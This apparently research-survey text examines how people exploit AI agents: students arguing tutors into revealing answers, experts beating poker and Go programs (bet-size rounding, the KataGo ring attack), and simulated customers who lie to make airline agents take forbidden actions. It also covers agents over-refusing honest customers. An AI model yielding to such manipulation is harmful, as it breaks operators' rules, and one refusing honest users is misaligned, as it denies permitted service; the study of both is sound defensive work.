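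The trained attacker learned by imitating conversations built from ready-made attacks and was not trained to beat any particular tutor, so its results are a lower bound on what a determined student could get. Against Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it succeeded 34% of the time, while messages that a language model had written in advance succeeded 52%. But it typically needed six to eleven turns to get an answer in maths, and many students would give up or do the problem themselves before then. Others would copy a message that had worked for a classmate. The attacker started afresh each time, so the study measures how weak a tutor is against a skilled opponent, not how quickly a class would find the weakness.

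### Gaming or a worked example

Asking for the answer isn't always misuse. A student who has tried a problem three times may learn more from seeing the solution than from a fourth hint, as they would from a worked example in a textbook. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), who studied logs from a geometry tutor, note that later work had improved students' gains between tests by prompting them to explain worked examples to themselves, though applying this in software had not been straightforward. Other researchers had already suggested a connection between the final hint and this kind of self-explanation.

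The same clicks can therefore mean different things. Two students who press the help button four times in five seconds look identical in the log until one copies the number and moves on while the other spends a minute working out where it came from. The observers in the 2004 classrooms would have recorded both as gaming if the clicks fell within a 20-second observation.

Whether taking an answer counts as gaming also depends on what the operator intended. If a teacher sets a problem as practice and the program offers the solution after an honest attempt, taking it is normal use. But if the problem counts towards a grade and the teacher allows only hints, arguing the tutor into revealing the answer is gaming. Zhao and colleagues accept that a tutor should ideally judge when to reveal an answer, but they limit their study to settings such as homework and assessments, where giving it in full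 is undesirable. A leak rate of 88% would matter much less for a student revising alone who can look up the solution in the back of a book.

Tutoring software can give the full solution to a problem, then set a similar one without help and count only the second. That way it doesn't have to guess whether a student wants to learn or only wants the answer. Studying the solution will probably enable a student to solve the second problem, but copying the answer won't help. Students could still take the second problem to another chatbot, so they would have to do a graded version in class.

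## Poker, Dota 2 and Go: expert players against agents trained by self-play

A fixed simulator never learns the agent's habits. One proposed remedy is *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself that improve as it does. If the simulated buyers had been learning too, they would have started holding out for 70, and the seller would no longer have profited from its falling price. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

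When Facebook's researchers trained a negotiation agent by self-play and updated both copies, its language drifted away from the way people write. Poker, Dota 2 and Go don't depend on language, so developers have used self-play at full scale in these games, and expert players have then looked for weaknesses in the agents. In the contests below, which took place between 2015 and 2024, experts studied one agent for days or years. The results are weak evidence of how strong today's programs are.

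### Claudico, 2015

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players bet on partly hidden cards and may bet any number of their chips. The game has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to compute a strategy for each one. Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, worked out its strategy on a smaller version of the game that allowed only some bet sizes. It played simulated hands against itself for months on a supercomputer, shifting towards the actions that would have done better.

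When a real opponent bet an amount Claudico had no strategy for, it rounded to one of the two nearest sizes. With bets written as fractions of the pot, the chance of rounding a bet $x$ down to $A$ and not up to $B$ was

$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

A bet of 100 into a pot of 500 is 0.2 of the pot. If the nearest sizes are no bet (0) and a quarter of the pot (0.25), the formula gives a one in six chance that Claudico carries on as if its opponent hadn't bet.

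In April and May 2015, four leading professionals each played 20,000 hands against the poker program Claudico, sharing a prize pool of $100,000 partly according to their results. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), written by one of Claudico's developers, reports that the players won by 732,713 chips, or 0.092 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet of 100 chips). The result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, and Carnegie Mellon University called it a statistical tie. Claudico was an improved version of a program that had beaten every rival in the 2014 computer poker competition. Its developers had tested it only against other programs, most of which, like Claudico, played a fixed strategy.

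Jason Les, one of the professionals, said that Claudico did not adjust to its opponents, so his team could keep using the same trick (Pempus, 2015, *Jason Les*). They made bets that fell between the sizes its strategy covered. In one hand, Claudico folded after putting in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because rounding had led it to play as if it had put in about 7,000. It needed to win only 25% of the time for a call to pay, and it would have won about 33% of the time against its opponent's hand. If it had put in only 7,000, it would have had to call 13,000 to win a total of 40,000. That call would have needed to win about 33% of the time, so folding would have been reasonable.

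The players shared what they found with each other, and readers of a popular poker forum picked out this hand and others in a thread with over 1,600 posts. Partway through the match, Claudico's makers removed its largest final-round bets because it was bluffing with the wrong hands. Les had enjoyed catching those bluffs, but another of the professionals, Dong Kim, later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making money on the large bets. Removing them may therefore have made it weaker. The two sides also disagree about Claudico's habit of opening with the minimum call. Les told Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* that it did this with too many bad hands, while Ganzfried believes the habit was profitable overall.

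The match can't show how much the players improved. If 80,000 hands were barely enough to establish who was better, the results of one day's play, about 6,000 hands, would be weak evidence of improvement.

### Libratus, 2017

The university's team scrapped Claudico and started again, according to Communications of the ACM. Libratus, its replacement, stopped rounding in the later part of each hand. From the third of the four betting rounds onwards, it calculated a reply to the exact amount its opponent had bet. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how it filled the remaining gaps in the first round:

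1. At the end of each day, it counted the opening-round bet sizes that its opponents had used most.
2. It picked several, favouring common sizes that were far from any it already knew.
3. Overnight, a supercomputer worked out a full strategy for replying to each one.
4. In the morning, Libratus added the replies whose calculations had settled down.

Libratus mostly did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes, because a player who departs from the equilibrium strategy to do so becomes exploitable. It used their bets only to find where its own strategy was coarse, so each fix worked against every opponent.

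Four professionals played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days for shares of $200,000. Two of them, Les and Kim, had also faced an earlier bot, Claudico. They "spent hours each night" reviewing the day's hands, according to TribLive's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (2017). At first this seemed to work. Good results on days four and six cut Libratus's lead from $193,000 to $51,000, as South China Morning Post's *The world's best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again* reports. Libratus then pulled away again. Another of the four, Jimmy Chou, told Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, that whenever they found a weakness, "it learns from us and the weakness disappears the next day."

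Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each player individually. Its win rate was about 93 after nine days, which implies about 184 over the remaining hands. An operator would see the rate fall if people were learning to beat an agent, though luck alone could produce a rise of this size. Chou may also have mistaken some lucky streaks for weaknesses in Libratus. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reports that the players never found a consistent way to win.

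### Measuring how much an agent could lose

A match against four people shows what those four could do to a program. Exploitability is what a perfect opponent could do:

$$\text{ex}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the agent's policy, $u(\sigma, \tau)$ is its average result against an opponent playing $\tau$, and $v$ is the average result that the safest policy guarantees. In small versions of poker, a computer can find the minimum by working through every position.

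Brown and Sandholm measured how much a perfect opponent could win from a poker program in a small game where the program had no strategy for one of the three bet sizes. The opponent could win 1.465 big blinds per hand if the program treated that bet as one of the sizes it knew, but only 0.119 if it calculated a new reply. For comparison, a player who folds every hand of ordinary heads-up poker loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Brown and Sandholm also note that removing a program's rarest actions helps it against opponents that don't adjust, but makes it more predictable and therefore easier to exploit. A developer who tested only against opponents that don't adjust would keep that change because the program's results would improve.

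For full-size poker, researchers settle for an imperfect attacker, whose winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect attacker could win. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports such a test on Hyperborean, one of the strongest programs of 2014. Hyperborean lost 721 thousandths of a big blind per hand when the attacker could only call or fold. It lost 4,675 when the attacker could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, about six times what a player would lose by folding every hand.

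### OpenAI Five's four days in public

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five. In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play its program, OpenAI Five, online for four days, to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five faced 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and won 99.4%, including games its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

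If the teams had been equally good and played equally often, those 42 wins would almost certainly have gone to 41 or 42 different teams. They went to 29, so at least 13 were repeat wins. Either a few teams were much better or played far more games than the rest, or they had found something that kept working. The totals can't distinguish these explanations, but each team's results in the order played would help.

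Four days also left little time for a method to spread. The average team played just over two games, so it had little practice against the agent.

### A blind spot in Go

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, came out in 2019. Professionals and amateurs practised with it for three years, apparently without finding its worst weakness.

Wang and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, a Go program, by training another program, the *adversary*, on games against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but could not see how the network worked inside. It first learned to get KataGo to end the game early while behind on points, which worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this with a rule and trained the adversary again.

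In the second, more serious method, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before it loses the whole ring. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo set to examine 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs because it has learned only how to beat KataGo.

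One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy himself. He won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others then used the method against KataGo and four other strong programs. The human players understood the idea well enough to adapt it, while the adversary, without further training, won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two of those programs.

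KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions with such rings, and added more as online players found new variants. The original adversary soon almost never won. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) shows that this repair and two others failed against newly trained adversaries. The table gives the results and the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

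| Repair | Best new attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, network of May 2023 | Ring, slightly changed | 47% (4,096) |
| More of the same, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096) |
| More of the same, December 2023 | A new trick: KataGo gives away two stones | 91% (512) |
| Positions from both attacks added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring with a small group inside | 42% (65,536) |
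| A different type of neural network | Ring | 78% (65,536) |

After the nine rounds of repairs, the program beat every earlier attacker. A fresh attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. But each repair taught the program only the examples it had seen, while a person who understands one ring can defend against all of them. The researchers suspect that self-play is partly to blame, because a program playing against itself rarely tests situations it doesn't understand.

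Libratus's repairs held up better, perhaps because it calculated a sound reply to every hand an opponent might hold instead of learning from examples. It was also tested far less thoroughly, by four people looking for weaknesses in the evenings for 20 days rather than by a program trained for the equivalent of thousands of days on one graphics processor.

### Trusting a model of the other side only partly

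An agent could instead practise against a simulator but hedge against its being wrong. In 2007, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed the *restricted Nash response*. They imagine that a hidden coin decides how the opponent plays. With probability $p$ the opponent follows your model, and otherwise it plays whatever is worst for you, knowing your policy. You choose the policy $\sigma$ that maximises

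$$p\,u(\sigma, \text{model}) + (1-p)\min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

This is the best response to the model when $p = 1$, as in ordinary training against a fixed simulator, and the equilibrium when $p = 0$. If you expect an opponent's new version to play three-quarters of its hands like the old one, you set $p$ to 0.75. The paper proves that, for any $p$ above 0, the resulting policy does at least as well against the model as any policy that is no more exploitable than it is.

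The experiments used limit poker, a simpler variant with fixed bet sizes, and eight programs as opponents. The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 thousandths of a bet per hand from it but lost to all the others, losing an average of 142 across the eight. The restricted response won 582 from A60 and an average of 78 across the eight. A near-equilibrium program won only 93 from A60 and averaged 56.

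In poker, the reply that is best for your opponent is also worst for you. In the falling-price example, the worst buyer for the seller is one who never buys, but that buyer gains nothing, so the free buyer is instead one who pays as little as possible.

| Seller's policy | Buyer follows the model | Buyer responds freely | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls from 100 to 70 | 30 | 10 | 28 | 20 | 14 |
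| Single price of 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Price falls from 100 to 80 | 30 | 20 | 29 | 25 | 22 |

The original falling price beats the single price only if $p$ exceeds one half, but the schedule that stops at 80 beats both at every $p$ between 0 and 1. So even a small doubt about the simulator breaks the tie that ordinary training leaves between the two schedules.

A company would still have to choose $p$, and the right value falls as more customers learn the schedule. To avoid guessing in their tests, Johanson and colleagues decided how much exploitability to accept (about a tenth of a bet per hand) and picked the $p$ that gave it. A company could likewise decide the most it is willing to lose on a sale and pick $p$ to match.

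### From games to conversations

Poker and Go have fixed lists of legal moves, so a program can search for the worst reply. A customer can write anything, so the free opponent in a restricted Nash response would have to be another language model trained to attack. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended uses than in Go, where programs failed even though they were already far better than people.

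The safety of an equilibrium also depends on the two sides wanting opposite things. This is roughly true of people haggling over a price, but a pupil and a tutor mostly want the same thing, as do an airline and a passenger trying to rebook a flight. A tutor built to do as well as possible against the worst-case pupil might refuse to give any hints.

Most customers are also unlike the professionals, who had prize money at stake and spent their evenings looking for faults. Like the students playing rock-paper-scissors, customers will usually win far less than the agent's exploitability would allow. But the Go case suggests that relying on this difference is risky. Thousands of people had used KataGo without anybody exploiting the rings, and once one group had run the search, others only had to copy the method.

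Libratus's overnight routine would work best for agents whose replies a company can calculate. A haggling agent, for example, could log the counteroffers it handles worst and recompute its price schedule overnight. But a company can't calculate the correct reply to a customer who says a parcel arrived broken, so it would need evidence about the parcel.

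## Two training remedies: simulated users who cheat, and retraining on real conversations

Besides self-play, developers have two ways to prepare a conversational agent for people who learn its habits. They can train it with simulated customers who are awkward or dishonest, or release it and retrain it on what real customers write.

### Awkward but honest customers

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated customers who are uncooperative in four ways. Some ask for things the agent can't do, some go off topic, some lose their temper, and some send messages that are too short or break off halfway. Another program tracks which facts the customer has passed on and makes sure the agent eventually gets everything it needs.

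The researchers tested five models on τ-bench and on a set of travel and restaurant bookings. Success rates fell most when customers wandered off the subject, averaging 29.1% lower than with cooperative customers. When customers got angry, the models apologised much more often, which used up their limited number of steps.

Shim and colleagues then trained a small model to imitate successful booking conversations. One version learned only from conversations with cooperative customers, and another from a mixture with equal shares of the four bad habits.

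| Simulated customer | Trained on cooperative customers only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Wanders off the subject | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% |

The mixture did not hurt performance with cooperative customers. It helped most when customers asked for something unavailable and the agent had to decline part of a request but still do the rest. However, the same simulator produced both the training and the test conversations, so some of the gain may come from the agent's familiarity with that simulator. Nine people judged whether the simulated customers seemed realistic, but none of them talked to the trained agent.

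A simulator can also be harder for an agent than real people are. *MIMESIS* reports that an agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading commercial models playing the customer. With two models that had not been trained as assistants, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. With simulators trained to imitate users, it stayed within 10.3 points of the human rate. The paper names GPT-5.5 as the agent, but the Carnegie Mellon researchers also got 63.6% from people using GPT-5.2. If the human conversations are the same, part of the gap between human and simulated results may come from the newer agent.

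Agents also pick up habits suited to the simulated user they train with. In a small exploratory test, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained the same model with a customer simulated by either a smaller or a larger model. After four passes through the tasks, each agent did better than the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. This pattern disappeared after eight passes. The paper trained each agent only once and drew no lasting conclusion about which simulated customer was better.

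A few groups have tested agents trained this way with people. In Suh and colleagues' study, participants preferred the assistant that had practised with a more realistic simulator. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a blind comparison in which 36 people had 239 conversations with two customer service agents, one trained on varied simulated customers and the other on the standard simulator. With about 120 conversations per agent, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 13 percentage points in success rates. The participants played scripted customers and were told to talk naturally, so the study bears on mismatch but provides little evidence about cheating.

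### Customers who know the rules and lie

None of these simulated customers tries to get more than they are due. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built a simulated customer that does. One language model picks out the company rules that stand in the way, another plans a false story, a third lists facts to withhold, and a fourth holds the conversation. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent carries out the forbidden action, such as cancelling a ticket when the rules don't allow it.

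The experiment covered 20 airline tasks with four attempts at each. A GPT-4o agent complied in 42.5% of attempts when an ordinary simulated customer asked for the forbidden action, and in 70.0% when it faced the planned attack. The attack succeeded in 55.0% of attempts without the step that picks out the relevant rules and in 46.6% without the planned story, so the lie accounted for most of the gain. In the shop tasks, where the agent only had to check the customer's identity before acting, GPT-4o failed in 2.5% of attempts.

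Nakash and colleagues tried to protect the agents by changing their instructions. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply worked best, but the attack still succeeded at least once in four attempts on more than 80% of the airline tasks. They did not train an agent on the attacks, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

The difference between 42.5% and 70.0% is a rough estimate of how much a dishonest customer gains by studying the company's rules and planning a story. It doesn't show how much they would gain from knowing the agent's habits, because the attackers started each attempt afresh. The researchers list this as a limitation.

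### A simulated user that learns too

The simulated student attacker in the tutoring study had learned to press for answers in general, but it did not change as the tutor changed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, a different group from the Liu and colleagues who trained the buyer agent, trained both sides in turn. They hold the simulated user fixed while the agent improves, then hold the agent fixed while the user improves, and repeat. The rewards after each exchange are

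$$r_{\text{agent}} = w_1\,\Delta s - w_2\,\lVert \hat z - z \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{user}} = -w_1\,\Delta s + w_3\,q$$

Here $\Delta s$ is how far the exchange moved the user's state of mind towards the agent's goal, such as deciding to give to charity. A separate, frozen model estimates that state as $z$, and $\hat z$ is the estimate the agent works from, so the second term penalises misreading the user. The $w$'s are weights. The user is rewarded for not being moved, and $q$ is 1 when a language-model judge finds the user's reply rational and −1 when it doesn't. Without $q$, the user could score well by refusing everything.

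The trained agent persuaded the resisting user to donate in 78.8% of 99 conversations. An agent with the same hand-written planning steps but no such training succeeded in 61.6%. Without the planning steps, the trained agent's rate fell to 62.6%, only five conversations ahead of an agent that had learned purely by imitation (57.6%).

In the bargaining task, the agent played a buyer and, surprisingly, reached its goal more often against a seller trained to resist (68.9% of conversations) than against one that merely imitated human sellers (62.1%). If we count only successes in which the seller behaved mostly rationally, the rates fall to 7.3% and 25.9%. Most of the buyer's wins therefore came from concessions that the judge rated irrational, and real sellers may not make them. People checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on the donation task and agreed with 91.8% of them, but no human bargained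 with the agent.

*SEAD* (2026) points out a further difficulty in customer service: customers decide for themselves whether they are satisfied, so a simulated customer trained to defeat the agent can do so whatever the agent does. The paper therefore splits the simulated customer into two programs. One learns which kinds of customer to send and is the only one trained against the agent. The other plays the chosen customer realistically and has no control over the result.

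Training the simulated user alongside the agent imitates how real customers adapt better than a fixed simulator does, because the simulated user can learn the current agent's habits. However, Liu and colleagues rewarded the simulated user for resistance rather than for its own profit, and they tested single conversations with users who had stopped learning.

### Suspicion of honest customers

An agent trained on simulated users who lie may start to treat honest users as liars too. One reason is that lying may be much more common in training than in real use. Suppose a certain kind of story appears in 80% of false refund claims and 10% of honest ones. If half the simulated customers are lying, a claim with that story is false 89% of the time, and refusing it is sensible. If only one real customer in a hundred is lying, a claim with that story is false 7% of the time, and an agent that still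 refused such claims would turn away about twelve honest customers for each liar it caught.

Shim and colleagues suggest training on equal shares of each type of customer as a reasonable default. This seems right for customers who are merely impatient or terse, since the agent should give them all the same service. Giving cheats an equal share is risky unless the agent also learns how rare they are or can check their claims against a record.

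Evidence on this drawback in service agents is thin. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested agents on refund requests where a shop's rules were ambiguous. With all four models tested, agents told to be direct refused most often and agents told to be very helpful refused least. The overall association was modest (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). So changing only an agent's manner can change who gets a refund, though a refusal is not necessarily a mistake when the rules are ambiguous.

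Other studies concern general chatbots and dangerous requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that stronger safety training can lead a model to refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Yet *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, so refusing more doesn't by itself make a model harder to fool. Because the study compared different models, it can't show what happens to one model as its developer adds more simulated cheaters to its training.

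A developer who adds cheats should test for both errors, and the honest test customers should include people whose true stories sound like lies.

### Logs that depend on the agent

Training an agent in live conversations with customers is risky, as *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) notes of an industrial sales agent. A company can instead save one version's conversations and train the next version on them, but those conversations only show how people behaved towards the old version.

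Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this problem for models that predict things. Their introductory example is a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. Write $\theta$ for the model's settings, $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once the bank uses it, and $\ell$ for the model's error on a case $Z$. Retraining picks the settings with the smallest average error on the latest data:

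$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A *stable point* is a setting $\theta_{PS}$ that this step leaves unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

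Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data shift when the model changes a little, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards away from its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how fast the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks towards zero if that number is below 1. Retraining therefore settles down if people react mildly enough to each change that the next version needs a smaller correction than the last.

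One of the paper's examples, a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, shows why a stable point need not be the best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts heads with probability $f$ and the coin then lands heads with probability $0.575 + 0.25f$. If the model starts at 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so retraining moves the prediction to 70%, then to 75%, then to 76.25%, until it settles at 76.7%. That prediction is exactly right, with an average squared error of 0.179. A model that always predicted 90% would be wrong, since the coin would land heads 80% of the time, but its error would be only 0.170 because its prediction makes the coin more predictable. Retraining can't find this model because each round treats the data as fixed, ignoring how the prediction changes the coin. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and best settings are close together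 when people react only slightly.

When people react strongly, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

### The falling price as a retraining cycle

The seller whose price falls from 100 to 70 can end up in a similar loop if it retrains at the end of each month when its profit has changed.

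| Month | Seller's policy | What buyers do | Average profit | What retraining on the logs produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price falls from 100 to 70 | Take the first acceptable price | 30 | No change |
| 2 | Price falls from 100 to 70 | Refuse until the price is 70 | 10 | A single price of 80 |
| 3 | Single price of 80 | Take the first acceptable price | 20 | The falling price again |

In the third month buyers gain nothing by waiting, so they accept at once. A seller who naively refits to that month's logs treats this as a fixed trait of buyers, concludes that the falling price would earn 30, and starts the loop again. Over the three months the seller earns an average of $(30 + 10 + 20)/3 = 20$, the same as if it had charged 80 throughout.

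This assumes that all buyers learn the schedule at the same moment, after exactly a month, and have gone back to their old behaviour by the time it returns. It also assumes that the same number of buyers come each month and that retraining is free. The seller must know that buyers value the good at 80, 90 or 100, because the second month's logs show only that buyers refuse every price above 70. A seller that took those logs literally would charge 70, see everybody accept and keep earning 10, and nothing in the new logs would correct the mistake.

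The timing matters too. If the falling price earns 30 for $a$ months and 10 for $b$ months before the seller drops it, and the single price then lasts $c$ months, the average profit is

$$\frac{30a + 10b + 20c}{a+b+c}$$

which exceeds 20 only if $a$ is greater than $b$. Faster retraining makes $b$ smaller. But buyers who remember the schedule will recognise it sooner each time it comes back, which makes $a$ smaller.

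The loop can also stop by luck. Against buyers who wait for the lowest price, the schedule that stops at 80 earns as much as the single price. If retraining happened to pick that schedule, buyers would still have a reason to wait, so the next month's logs would look the same and the seller would keep that schedule.

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the loop. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which isn't true with most customers. Here, the same schedule earned 30 in one month and 10 in the next. The theorem also requires an error measure with a simple bowl shape, which language model training doesn't have. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when people react strongly,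 a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. It extends the idea of stability to a mixture of models.

Hardt (2026) is more hopeful in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He proves that if some part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, suitably restrained retraining converges towards that part, however strongly the model affects the rest. In the market, the good's worth to each buyer doesn't depend on the seller's schedule, but the number of refusals does. The proof concerns prediction, not bargaining, but it suggests retraining on signals the model doesn't affect. For a refund agent, a courier's damage record is a better basis than how upset the customer sounded.

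### Planning for the response

Instead of waiting for people to react, a company can choose a policy on the assumption that they will. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied this in 2016 under the name *strategic classification*. In the usual example, a bank announces how it scores loan applicants, and the applicants then change whatever they can change cheaply. Perdomo and colleagues simulate this with real credit records. If the bank puts weight $\theta$ on a feature $x$, such as the number of open credit lines, the applicant changes it to

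$$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$$

Applicants manipulate a feature more when its weight is larger or when it is easier to change (a larger $\varepsilon$), but their real ability to repay stays the same. A bank that plans ahead accounts for this manipulation before it picks $\theta$.

The best policy chosen this way is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the company as leader. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, it is the best setting, not just a stable one. In the laboratory games, people gained when a fast-adapting machine let them lead, and a seller that retrains quickly on refusals makes the same mistake by letting buyers lead. A seller that planned ahead would expect buyers to wait, so it would never offer 70 and would earn at least 20 from the first month. Planning ahead requires a good guess about what people can change and how hard each change is for them. If few buyers ever learn the schedule,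 the cautious seller gives up some profit.

### Who fills the logs

Live logs also over-represent the people who use an agent most. Suppose 1% of customers are trying to cheat and each starts 20 conversations, while everybody else starts one. Cheats then account for about 17% of the logs, and an agent retrained on them could become as suspicious as one trained on too many simulated liars. Counting each customer once would correct this, unless the cheats open new accounts. Customers who left after one bad conversation appear only once, and people who heard about it and stayed away don't appear at all.

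Revilla and Saenz say Maersk's negotiating agent grew smarter as it dealt with suppliers, but they don't describe what it learned from or how it would have done without the learning. To measure the effect of such learning, a company would have to keep a randomly chosen group of customers on the old version, move the others to the new one, and follow both groups long enough for people to learn how each version behaves. If the new version did better at first and the difference then disappeared, customers would have adapted to it.
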